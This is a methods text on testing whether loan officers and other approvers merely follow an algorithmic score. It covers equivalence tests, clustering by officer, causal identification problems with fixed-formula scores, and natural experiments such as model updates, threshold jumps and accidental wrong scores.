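A test may find no effect of case facts because there were too few overrides to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call reporting such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. In a test of approvers, this mistake would mean treating a result from a small sample as evidence that officers merely follow the score.

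An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The analyst first sets a margin, the smallest effect of interest, and then tests two hypotheses: that the true effect is above the margin, and that it is below the negative of the margin. If the analyst can reject both, they conclude that the effect is too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two values.

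Suppose the lender's analyst sets a margin of two percentage points for the effect of arrears on refusals among loans recommended for approval. The table compares the lender's log with a log ten times as large.

| Log | Refused, with arrears | Refused, without arrears | Difference (points) | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 loans | 5 of 200 | 23 of 1,200 | 0.58 | −1.35 to 2.51 |
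| 14,000 loans | 50 of 2,000 | 230 of 12,000 | 0.58 | −0.03 to 1.19 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The smaller log is inconclusive, because an effect of 2.5 points is still plausible. The larger one rules out an effect of two points in either direction. (With only five refusals in one group, the analyst should use an exact method for the final figures, but the contrast would remain.)

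In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) advises researchers to set the margin before the analysis, because otherwise they can widen it until the result fits. Drug regulators conventionally treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the average drug exposure they produce lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Approvers have no such convention. A lender might base the margin on the number of people affected. Among 200 applicants with arrears, a margin of two percentage points means that up to four extra refusals would count as negligible, and someone should be prepared to justify that choice.

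Testing all the facts together takes fewer tests but needs a more careful choice of margin. Campbell and Lakens (2019) developed a test of whether a set of predictors together explains less than a chosen share of the variation in an outcome, in *Can we disregard the whole model?* *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (2020) extends it to observational data, in which researchers do not choose the predictors' values. Both tests are for linear regression, so an analyst would have to adapt them to approvals and refusals, for example by resampling the log.

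If the analyst applied a margin of five percentage points to the overall share and had enough data, they would conclude that the fraud notes in the previous section were negligible, even though the notes accounted for 24 of the 58 overrides. Setting the margin for the affected group, such as applicants with a note, would avoid this mistake.

### Approvers as clusters

The calculations so far have treated the 2,000 decisions as independent. But if 20 officers made 100 each, decisions by the same officer will tend to be similar. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing the officer doesn't help predict the outcome and 1 if each officer always does the same thing.

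To convert clustered cases into an equivalent number of independent ones, the analyst divides by the *design effect*. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it for clusters of *m* cases as

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 100 cases per officer and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The 2,000 decisions then carry as much information about the overall override rate as 336 independent ones, and the 95% interval widens from 2.2–3.6% to about 1.1–4.7%. An ICC of 0.05 is not small for a rare outcome. When the average override rate is 2.9%, it means officers' true rates have a standard deviation of almost four percentage points.

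Collecting more decisions from the same officers hardly helps.

| Officers | Decisions each | Total decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 393 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 3,361 |

With 20 officers and this ICC, even an unlimited number of decisions would provide no more information than 400 independent ones. This loss of information is usually smaller when the analyst compares cases handled by the same officer, such as applicants with and without arrears, because the officer's general strictness affects both groups. But officers may differ in how they treat arrears, and the analysis has to allow for that.

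#### When two people make all the overrides

An average override rate may not match any individual officer's rate. The lender's 58 overrides could come from 20 officers with about three each, or from two officers with 29 each and eighteen with none. The average is 2.9% either way, but in the second case two officers override 29% of recommendations and the other eighteen have overridden none in 1,800 decisions. If those eighteen have the same underlying rate, the rule of three gives it an upper bound of about 0.2%.

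The second pattern also provides much less information about officers in general. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* calculates the ICC from the actual design effect by reversing the formula above. Here the variance of the overall rate is about 28 times what it would be with independent cases, which gives an ICC of 0.28. The 2,000 decisions therefore provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. Any rule that predicts overrides from case facts would describe how only two of the twenty officers work.

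The overrides may be concentrated in these two officers simply because they are senior and receive every doubtful file, while the software sends the easy ones to everyone else. The analyst should first find out how cases are assigned, then compare officers' override rates on similar cases.

#### Estimating each officer's rate

A *multilevel model* estimates the rates of all the officers together. One common version is

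log-odds of override = α + β*x* + *u*ⱼ

where *x* stands for the facts of the case and *u*ⱼ is officer *j*'s departure from the average. The model assumes that these departures follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. An officer's estimated rate is then a compromise between the officer's own record and the group average. The fewer cases the officer has, the closer the estimate lies to the average.

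The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the beta-binomial, a simpler model that leaves out case facts. If the average override rate is 2.9% and the ICC is 0.05, the estimated rate for an officer with *k* overrides in *n* cases is (*k* + 19 × 0.029)/(*n* + 19). This is equivalent to adding 19 imaginary cases at the average rate to each officer's record, where 19 is 1/0.05 − 1.

| Officer's record | Raw rate | Estimated rate |
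|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 12.2% |
| 29 of 100 | 29% | 24.8% |

A new officer with no overrides in ten cases therefore gets a nearly average estimate, because ten cases are far too few to suggest copying. The analyst should report the raw counts and an interval with each estimate, and avoid ranking officers whose intervals overlap. If the officers fall into two groups, as in the example with eighteen zeros, a bell curve fits them badly, and the model will make the groups look more alike than they are.

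Standard sample-size formulas do not suit these models well because, according to Shamsutdinova and colleagues, closed-form methods handle clustered data poorly. The analyst should instead simulate logs with the actual number of officers and their actual caseloads.

### Rebalancing, searching and pooling

When one outcome is much rarer than the other (*class imbalance*), analysts often copy the rare cases or give them more weight. This can bring overrides back into a mined rule, as in the earlier loan example, but copying 58 overrides ten times adds no new evidence. The analyst should calculate intervals and *p*-values from the original data and keep the copies out of the test data. Rebalancing also inflates the predicted probability of an override, so the analyst should correct that probability before interpreting it.

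Dropping some agreements can save reading when the evidence is in paper files. The analyst can read all 58 overrides and a random sample of four agreements for each, or 290 files. This sample is typically about 80% as statistically efficient as all 2,000 files for estimating the effect of a single fact. In logistic regression, as van Smeden and colleagues note, sampling by outcome changes only the intercept, so the estimated effects of the facts remain valid.

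False alarms become more common when the analyst tests many attributes at many branch points. With eight branch points and 25 attributes at each, about ten of the 200 tests will be significant at the 5% level even if no attribute affects the decision. The *Bonferroni* method divides 5% by the number of tests, so each test must be significant at the 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but with 58 overrides it may also hide real effects. An analyst who wants to choose facts for further investigation can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of findings that are false, which is less strict.

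Counting the tests can be hard because a decision tree, for example, tries every possible cut-off for income and reports only the best. The shuffling test from the previous section accounts for all these attempts if the analyst repeats the entire search after each shuffle. A simpler safeguard is to search the earlier part of the log and test the one or two best candidates on the later part. An analyst who uses equivalence tests to claim that none of ten facts matters needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim already requires showing that every effect lies within its margin.

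In this example, pooling decisions made under several versions of the model to make up for scarce overrides makes something look like a reason for overrides when it isn't.

| | Paper applications overridden | Online applications overridden | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 5% |
| Version 2 | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 6 of 750 (0.8%) | 0.8% |
| Pooled | 42 of 1,050 (4%) | 16 of 950 (1.7%) | 2.9% |

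Officers treat paper and online applications identically under each version, but in the pooled log they appear more than twice as likely to override on paper applications. This is because most paper applications arrived while version 1 was in use, and officers overrode that version more often. Adding the model version as a column fixes this. Before combining cases from the two versions, the analyst should also check that a score of 640 means the same under both and that the facts have similar effects under each.

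### A short checklist before the analysis

The medical reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, according to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, asks researchers to explain and justify their sample size. An organisation testing its approvers has an extra reason to do so in advance, because it may prefer one answer. Before looking at which facts predict the overrides, the analyst should write down:

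- the number of overrides in each direction, for each approver and each model version;
- the branch point to test, and every candidate fact with the number of parameters it uses;
- the precision that the override rate needs, and the sample size that follows;
- the margin for each equivalence test, with the reason for choosing it;
- the assumed ICC, and how the model will handle differences between approvers;
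- the correction for multiple tests, or the period reserved for confirming what a search finds;
- the wording to use if the result is inconclusive.

If the log is too small, the analyst can cover a longer period, include more approvers or shorten the list of facts. Riley and colleagues advise choosing which facts to cut without looking at their estimated effects, because keeping the ones that appear to matter would bring back the overfitting that a shorter list is meant to prevent.

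## Why agreement does not prove that approvers follow the score

More cases make the estimate of the agreement rate more precise, but they do not reveal what causes the agreement. To work out the possible causes, analysts draw a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second.

### The causal graph of a loan decision

The graph for a loan decision might contain these arrows:

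- Evidence about the applicant, such as income and arrears, affects the score.
- The score, compared with the threshold, determines the recommendation.
- The recommendation may affect the officer's decision.
- The evidence may also affect the decision directly, if the officer reads the file.
- Information missing from the log, such as an interview, may affect the decision, and it may be related to the score too.

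Officers follow the recommendation if there is an arrow from it to their decision, and they merely follow it if the evidence affects the decision only through the recommendation. Officers can agree with the recommendation because they follow it or because the evidence leads them directly to the same decision, so a high agreement rate does not show which arrows exist.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies a graph of the same shape. In one of its examples, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The same mathematics applies here, although the outcome is the officer's decision rather than the customer's default.

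### Two officers and one income floor

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants 600 or above if they earn at least 30,000 a year and below 600 otherwise, and recommends approving those who score at least 600. Officer C copies the recommendation without opening the file. Officer D never looks at the score, and approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 and rejects everyone else. If each officer handles 1,000 applications, 700 of them from people who earn at least 30,000, both will approve those 700 and reject the other 300, matching the model's recommendation every time.

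| Recommendation | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 700 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 300 |

Adding income to the analysis does not help distinguish C from D. Income predicts all of D's decisions because D uses it, and all of C's because C follows a recommendation that depends on it. Their decisions would differ only if the model changed. For example, if a new model required an income of 32,000, C would refuse an applicant who earns 31,000 and D would approve them. The old log contains no applicant who earned 31,000 and received the recommendation "refuse".

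*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates agreement from influence by comparing what a person would decide with and without seeing the recommendation. This gives four classes of decision.

| Class | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | decision matches it | decision matches it |
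| Yielding | decision differs | decision matches it |
| Contrarian | decision matches it | decision differs |
| Never aligned | decision differs | decision differs |

At the lender from earlier sections, approvers agreed with the recommendation in 1,942 of 2,000 decisions. Each of these agreements is either always aligned or yielding, and showing the recommendation changed only the yielding ones. The log is compatible with any number of yielding decisions from 0 to 1,942.

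Approvers' behaviour can also change over time. Some people defer more as they get used to a tool (*automation bias*), while others start to ignore it after too many warnings (*alert fatigue*). Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes. An average over a two-year log could hide the fact that an officer who read every file at first had stopped reading them by the end.

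### A score that never varies for the same file

The usual remedy for confounding is *adjustment*, which means comparing cases that have the same evidence but different recommendations. It requires *positivity*, a condition that Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues (2020), in *Process Mining Meets Causal Machine Learning*, write as

P(*A* = *a* | *X* = *x*) > 0 for every *a* and every *x*

Applicants with any given case facts *X* must have some chance of receiving each recommendation *A*.

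Scoring models usually violate this condition because they are fixed formulas. Applicants with identical inputs get the same score, so if the threshold stays at 600, the model never recommends refusing an applicant whose inputs produce a 640. The analyst therefore cannot compare that applicant with one who had the same inputs but was recommended for refusal. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) studies US bail hearings in which a fixed formula combines three risk scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's tolerance of risk, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. It uses a randomised trial to measure how the system affected judges.

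Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover the effect of a fixed-formula score from the recorded data, however many cases there are. Let *M*(*x*, *s*) be the average outcome for applicants with facts *x* if someone set their score to *s*, and let *f*(*x*) be the score that the model actually calculates. Now define another function,

*h*(*x*, *s*) = *M*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

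which ignores the displayed score and works it out again from the facts. In every recorded case *s* equals *f*(*x*), so *M* and *h* fit the data equally well. They differ only for combinations of facts and score that never occurred.

Regression has the same problem. Let *R* be 1 if the recommendation is "approve" and *I* be 1 if the applicant earns at least 30,000, with both 0 otherwise. The decisions of Officers C and D fit the equation

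outcome = α*R* + β*I*

for any α and β that add up to 1. Setting α to 1 describes C, and setting it to 0 describes D. Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, use a similar equation to show that infinitely many answers fit when one variable is a function of another. Software may drop one of the two columns or divide the weight between them, and neither result is evidence about the officers.

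If a log contains all of a model's inputs, applicants who look identical in the log have the same score, so the log offers no comparison between different scores. Real logs often lack some inputs, so applicants who look identical can have different scores. Comparing these applicants is usually confounded, because the missing inputs that change the score may also affect the officer's decision. For example, if the model uses an applicant's bank balance and the officer sees the same balance in the file, the balance may explain both the score and the decision. The comparison would avoid this problem if officers couldn't see the missing inputs and those inputs were unrelated to anything else officers use, which is probably rare.

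*Causal discovery* algorithms, which try to infer the graph from the data, can also fail here. One standard method, the PC algorithm, removes the link between two variables if they become independent when other variables are held constant. Suppose officers merely follow the score. Among applicants with the same evidence, the score never varies, so it can't help predict the decision, and the algorithm removes the link between score and decision. Among applicants with the same score, the evidence doesn't help predict the decision either, so the algorithm removes that link too. The resulting graph shows a decision with no cause. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) warns that the PC algorithm is unreliable when one variable determines another. Other researchers have adapted such algorithms to detect these relationships, but according to *Causal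 Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the adapted versions still leave several graphs possible and do not allow for hidden common causes.

### What extra assumptions buy

An analyst can learn more by assuming, for example, that officers' own judgement changes only gradually with the evidence. Applicants who score 599 and 600 are nearly the same, so under this assumption, a jump in approvals from 20% to 85% between those scores must be due to the recommendation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning can identify the recommendation's effect for all applicants, provided that the effects of the facts and the recommendation add up. Both assumptions could fail at a lender. Officer D's income floor is not gradual and produces the same jump, and the effects don't add up if officers use the recommendation only in doubtful cases.

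It also helps if officers judge more simply than the model does. In a simplified version of an example by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, an officer's leaning towards approval is α*x* + β*s*, where *x* is income and *s* is the score, and the model calculates *s* = *x*² + *x*. Substituting the score gives

leaning = (α + β)*x* + β*x*²

We can estimate β, the influence of the score, from the curve in the data. If the model had calculated *s* = *x*, we could have estimated only the sum α + β. This method assumes that officers respond linearly to income, which is risky, particularly if the model learned its curve from the same officers' past decisions.

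Puli and colleagues propose a different condition, *causal redundancy*. For loans, it requires that the score affect the decision only through the number on the screen, and that officers never reconstruct the equivalent of the score from the file. The effect is identifiable under this condition and some technical ones. But using it means assuming that nobody works like Officer D, and the analyst wanted to find out whether anyone does.

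Mistakes in the data may be more useful. If a clerk mistypes an income, the model scores the wrong figure, while the officer can read the right one on the payslip. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that such errors can identify the effect if the analyst knows enough about how they arise. Adding randomness to the score would be more dependable, but it requires changing the process, not just analysing its log. In every case, the log must contain the score. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, repeats this requirement and still describes identifiability as an important practical obstacle.

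### Other distortions and their direction

#### Training on past approvals

Many models learn from the past decisions of the people they later advise. A high score then means roughly that those people used to approve similar applicants. If they keep their old habits, they will agree with the model even if they ignore it, so training on past approvals makes following the score look more common than it is.

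The university in the admissions experiment had models of this kind, which Lee and colleagues trained on one or two earlier admissions cycles to predict admission rather than later grades. The models ranked regular applicants with an area under the curve of 0.87 to 0.88 on held-out decisions from before the experiment. Yet showing officers the higher of two scores had little effect on admission. Even among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was a drop of about half a percentage point.

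Retraining can make the problem worse. If each new version of the model learns from decisions the previous version influenced, the model and the officers may converge until successive versions give almost the same scores. Agreement is then very high, and even a change of model changes few recommendations.

#### Selection by score

Some lenders decide which applications to send to officers partly by score, which can make officers look more independent than they are. Suppose 500 applicants have high scores and 500 have low ones. In each group, a branch employee has raised concerns about 100 applicants, but the log does not record these concerns. Software sends officers all the low-scoring applications but only the high-scoring ones with a concern. The officers never look at the score. They refuse 60% of applicants with a concern and 10% of the others.

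| Applications that officers review | Number | With a concern | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Low score | 500 | 100 | 100 (20%) |

The officers ignore the score but appear to work against it. If they did follow it to some extent, this pattern could cancel out the effect of their following it. The pattern arises because the data include only cases sent for review. Being sent for review is a *collider*, a variable with two causes, which here are the score and the concern. *The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) explains that restricting the data by a collider can create a correlation between its causes.

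Other routing rules can weaken or strengthen the match between scores and decisions. If officers receive only applicants who score between 550 and 650, they see no clear cases, so the score predicts their decisions less well than it would across all applicants. If software sends the doubtful cases to a specialist team, the other officers will agree with the model more often.

#### Interviews and documents outside the log

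The effect of evidence missing from the log depends on whether that evidence is related to the score. Suppose officers ignore the score and approve only the applicants who interview well. Businesses with sound finances tend both to interview well and to be recommended for approval, so 90% of recommended applicants interview well, compared with 20% of the others. If the software recommends approval for 700 of 1,000 applicants, officers will agree with it 870 times. The score will also still predict their decisions after the analyst adjusts for every fact in the log, because the log omits the interview. The analyst would therefore overestimate how much officers follow the score.

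If the missing evidence is unrelated to the score, it makes decisions harder to predict and can make approvers look inconsistent. In the admissions experiment, for example, officers could read recommendation letters that the models never received. Two applicants with the same score and the same recorded facts could therefore get different decisions for a good reason that the data do not contain.

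#### House rules and pressure to comply

House rules can force officers to follow the recommendation or, like Officer D's income floor, make them agree without following it. Softer pressure can also make people comply. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people who are personally worse off when they depart from advice, such as a judge who is reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail someone. These people respond to the recommendation more than their own information justifies. Similarly, a loan officer who must justify each override in writing might approve a loan while privately disagreeing. However, Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and others on a child-welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

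#### Hard cases for particular officers

*Feature Recommendation for Structural Equation Model Discovery in Process Mining* (Qafari and van der Aalst, 2021) describes a consultancy where most deviations from the process occur in cases handled by the most experienced employees. This may be because those employees receive the most complicated cases, so the pattern doesn't show that experience makes people reckless.

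Officers' override rates can also differ only because their cases differ. Suppose every officer overrides 1% of simple cases and 10% of complex ones. A senior officer whose cases are 80% complex will override 8.2% of recommendations, and a junior officer whose cases are 10% complex will override 1.9%. The senior officer will seem independent and the junior one will seem to follow the score, although both are equally likely to override any given case. If the log does not record complexity, adjusting for the facts it does record will only partly correct the comparison.

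### Unpredictable decisions may not involve judgement

Conversely, officers may merely follow the score even when it predicts their decisions poorly. An officer who copies every recommendation but clicks the wrong button in one case out of ten has an agreement rate of 90%. So does a colleague who reads every file and overrides a tenth of the recommendations. The careless officer is still merely following, because the facts of the case affect their decisions only through the recommendation.

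If the log records the careful officer's reasons, the analyst can tell the two officers apart by testing whether recorded facts predict their overrides. But if the reasons come from interviews that the log doesn't record, both officers' overrides may look random.

Circumstances unrelated to the applicant can also affect decisions. A branch that has used up its lending budget may refuse everyone in the last week of the month. A tired officer with 60 files waiting may refuse incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing documents. Qafari and van der Aalst's software can add measures of workload to the data, such as the number of customers waiting, and an analyst should include them. If overrides depend on the date or the queue but not on the applicant, they are poor evidence of individual assessment. However, a link between overrides and workload may still reflect differences between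 applicants, since busy weeks may bring different kinds of applicants.

### What causal process mining offers

Process-mining researchers have developed methods for estimating causes from event logs. *SCOPE* (2025) points out that these logs reflect the organisation's policy at the time. In its example, customers who choose to attend a bank's money-management workshop may already have better financial habits, so their later repayments do not show whether the workshop helped.

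Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues look for actions that would improve an outcome. Their method first finds candidate actions that often occur together with the outcome. It then builds an *uplift tree*, which searches for groups of cases in which the action makes the largest difference:

uplift = P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 1, *X* = *x*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 0, *X* = *x*)

They applied it to the 2017 loan log, with the customer's choice of an offer as the outcome. One resulting recommendation was to extend repayment from at most 48 months to more than 120 for customers with credit scores between 899 and 943 and a first withdrawal below 8,304 euros. Staff can vary the repayment period, so similar customers may well have received different periods, which makes a comparison at least possible.

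The comparison fails when the action is the model's recommendation. At the lender with the income floor, nobody in a group of applicants who all earn more than 30,000 has the recommendation "refuse", so the second term of the formula cannot be calculated. The tree also penalises splits that separate treated from untreated cases, so it would tend to avoid splitting on income and leave high and low earners in the same group. Within such a group, the calculated uplift is 100 percentage points both for Officer C, who follows the score, and for Officer D, who ignores it. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't adjust for causes outside the log, and they advise a randomised test before anyone acts on the results.

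Qafari and van der Aalst instead use *structural equation models*, which calculate each variable from its causes plus random noise. An analyst can set one variable to a chosen value and recalculate the others. They simulated 1,000 software projects in which a hidden variable, complexity, lengthened both planning and development. The two durations were strongly correlated, but changing the planning time had no effect on development time. Without data on complexity, their algorithm found links between the variables but could establish little about which caused which. After they added complexity, the model's estimates were close to the true relationships. For instance, it estimated that each unit of complexity adds 5.01 people to a team, and the true figure was 5.

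They could add complexity as a variable because they knew a good substitute for it, planning time divided by ten. An analyst studying loan officers is unlikely to have such a substitute for the impression an applicant made in an interview. The method also assumes that no hidden common causes remain. For numerical data, the software assumes straight-line relationships, which fit a sharp approval threshold poorly.

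*Case Level Counterfactual Reasoning in Process Mining* (2021), by the same authors, uses these models to estimate what would have happened in an individual case. The test of approvers needs this kind of estimate, such as whether an applicant would still have got the loan if the screen had shown "refuse". But the estimate comes from the equations, and those for Officers C and D fit the log equally well.

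Fournier and colleagues use the times at which activities occur to test whether one activity's timing depends on another's. Their method might show that officers can't approve a loan until the system has calculated a score, but not whether a score of 640 instead of 590 changed the decision. It also assumes that the log contains all common causes.

Jandaghi Alaee's thesis, *Data-Driven Causal Decision Support for Business Process Management*, may offer the causal method closest in aim. It criticises existing causal models of process decisions for ignoring potential confounders. It uses expert knowledge to add unobserved factors to the causal graph and considers which missing data would be worth collecting. For a lender, that could mean asking officers to record the result of each interview. This would reduce one source of confounding, but the score would still not vary among applicants with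 identical inputs.

### What an observational result may claim

For the lender with 97.1% agreement, the analyst could report that the log is consistent both with officers who merely follow the recommendation and with officers who weigh the same evidence the same way the model does.

From the log alone, anywhere between zero and 97.1% of these decisions could be cases of following. The upper limit is the agreement rate, because an officer who would have accepted either recommendation must have agreed with the one that appeared. This leaves aside anyone who deliberately does the opposite of what the screen shows.

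The same data would not justify concluding that officers rubber-stamp applications, or that they would have made the same decisions without the model. Even if a recorded fact predicted decisions among applicants with the same displayed score, the log would not show how often the score changed a decision. To estimate that, the organisation needs cases in which the recommendation differed for a reason unrelated to the applicant.

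## Use changes, random assignment and planted errors to test for following

A recommendation can differ for reasons unrelated to the applicant if the lender replaces its model, a database fails, or someone assigns recommendations at random. The easiest tests use such differences in old records. Stronger tests change what approvers see, which takes more work and can put applicants at risk.

### Compare decisions before and after the score's introduction

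If approvers once worked without a score, the analyst can run the model on those older cases and check whether decisions matched its recommendations more often once approvers could see them.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, made this comparison at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the US, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline the investigation. Among cases that met the condition for this label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the change to 71% after it. The overall share investigated stayed at around 45%, so the mix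 of cases investigated had changed.

A shift in decisions after a score is introduced shows following only if nothing else pushed decisions towards the score at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in the county's policies or in the calls it received. But the supervisor rule began at the same time as the score, so the rise of 13 percentage points combines the effects of the information and of making overrides harder. Training sessions or a new manager can cause the same problem elsewhere. If an organisation introduces the score in different offices on different dates, the analyst can check whether each office's decisions shift when it starts using the score.

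The first months may also be unusual. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time.

### Use a model update

A model update can change the recommendation for applicants in the same circumstances as earlier ones. The analyst runs both the old and new versions on every application from before and after the update, then separates the applicants on whom the versions disagree from the rest. If a lender's old model recommends approval for incomes of at least 30,000 and its new one requires 32,000, the versions disagree on applicants who earn at least 30,000 but less than 32,000.

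| Applicant's income | Approved before the update | Approved after the update | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000–31,999 (recommendation changes to "refuse") | 180 of 200 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | −35 |
| 32,000 or more (recommendation stays "approve") | 736 of 800 (92%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | −2 |

Approvals fell slightly even where the recommendation stayed the same, perhaps because officers had become more cautious. Subtracting that fall leaves an effect of −33 points. This *difference-in-differences* calculation assumes that, without the update, approvals would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

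The assumption fails if officers had their own reason to become stricter with the affected applicants. For example, rising rents might make an income of 31,000 look inadequate to both the officers and the new model's developers. A memo explaining the new income requirement would also influence officers directly. If the lender trained the new model on recent decisions, the model may have learned a change that officers had already made.

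The average also hides differences between officers. An effect of −33 points could mean that a third of them copy every recommendation, or that all of them sometimes defer to the model. Officer C from the previous section, who copies the recommendation, would show a drop of 100 points, and Officer D, who applies a personal income floor of 30,000, would show none.

#### Detect a change that nobody announced

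Analysts usually know when a model changed, but not when an approver's habits did. *Online decision mining* monitors the rule behind decisions as new events arrive. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* describes software that learns a decision tree from an initial batch of cases, 200 by default. It then tracks the tree's accuracy, the share of cases taking each path, and the average values in the data. If a detector called ADWIN finds a significant difference between older and newer stretches of these figures, the software learns a new tree from recent cases. In the paper's example, a lender orders an extensive check for loans above 80,000 until stricter regulation lowers the limit to 50,000.

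It helps to monitor how accurately two rules predict each approver's decisions, one using the displayed recommendation and the other using only the facts of the case. When the lender's model starts requiring an income of 32,000, the recommendation still predicts all of Officer C's decisions, but the rule "approve at 30,000 or more" no longer does. For Officer D, the income rule still predicts every decision and the recommendation becomes less accurate. If 5% of applicants earn between 30,000 and 31,999, the less accurate rule drops from 100% to 95% accuracy for each officer.

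An alarm can go off even when the rule hasn't changed. In a recession, for example, incomes fall and refusals rise even if officers keep the same standards. Alarms may also come late, because the software feeds running averages to the detector. After 1,000 decisions predicted with 95% accuracy, another 50 predicted with 50% accuracy lower the running average only to 92.9%. An analyst would notice the change sooner by looking at recent decisions separately.

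### Look for a jump at the threshold

A lender with a fixed score threshold, say 600, can compare applicants just above and just below it. This method is called *regression discontinuity*.

| Score | Recommendation | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 570–579 | refuse | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| 580–589 | refuse | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| 590–599 | refuse | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| 600–609 | approve | 156 of 200 (78%) |
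| 610–619 | approve | 162 of 200 (81%) |
| 620–629 | approve | 168 of 200 (84%) |

The two middle rows differ by 60 percentage points, but approvals rise by about three points per row anyway. To allow for this, the analyst fits a straight line to the rows on each side of the threshold and extends both lines to the threshold. The lines reach it at 19.5% and 76.5%, so the jump is 57 points, with a 95% interval from about 48 to 66.

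The jump measures the recommendation's effect if everything else that matters to officers changes gradually around 600. Several things could violate this:

- A clerk who knows the threshold might re-enter an applicant's details until a 597 becomes a 600. Applicants just above the line would then differ from those just below it, and the log would probably show unusually few scores of 595–599 and unusually many of 600–604.
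- The threshold may trigger something besides the recommendation. In Allegheny County, the condition for the "mandatory" label also triggered the supervisor rule, so a jump there would combine the two.
- Officers may have a rule of their own at the same point, as Officer D does. If the lender moves its threshold to 620, a jump caused by the recommendation should move to 620 as well, while one caused by an officer's own rule should stay where it was.

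The estimate applies only to applicants near the threshold, whose cases are often the hardest to decide. Officers who follow the recommendation at a score of 600 may well ignore it at 450.

### Learn from accidental wrong scores

Call workers in Allegheny County sometimes saw a wrong score, because database queries had returned zeros for some of the facts about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones displayed.

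Comparing cases with the same displayed score tests whether workers merely followed it. If they did, the correct score would make no difference to their decisions. But when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. They also investigated 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label, but 57% of those that had received it by mistake. So the workers used something besides the displayed score, such as the call itself or the county's records.

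Comparing cases that had the same correct score but different displayed scores tests whether the displayed score had any effect. Among cases that should have had the "mandatory" label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of a child leaving home was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% when the score was introduced. If seeing a high score caused that rise, it should not have occurred among families whose displayed scores were wrongly low.

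One possible explanation is that the errors were not random. A zero is only wrong if the true value isn't zero, so the fault mostly affected families who had something on record. Workers could still look up that record, which may have made their risk easier to see. A lender's analyst would have the same concern about mistyped incomes if one branch made most of the mistakes and also had the strictest officers.

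Errors that make a score too high also need separate analysis from errors that make it too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland in which judges tended to follow sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly too harsh.

### Ask for a blind second decision

An organisation can also estimate what approvers would have decided without the score. The analyst draws a random sample of decided files, removes the score, the recommendation and the first decision from each, and gives each file to another officer.

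Suppose these blind reviewers match the hidden recommendation in 86% of files at the lender with 97.1% agreement. Showing the recommendation then raised agreement by 11.1 percentage points. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, this is the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. At most 14% of decisions can be yielding, because officers would have disagreed with the recommendation only that often without seeing it. The yielding share is therefore between 11.1% and 14%, whereas the log alone was consistent with any share from 0% to 97.1%. A sample of 400 files would add an uncertainty of about 3.4 points in either direction.

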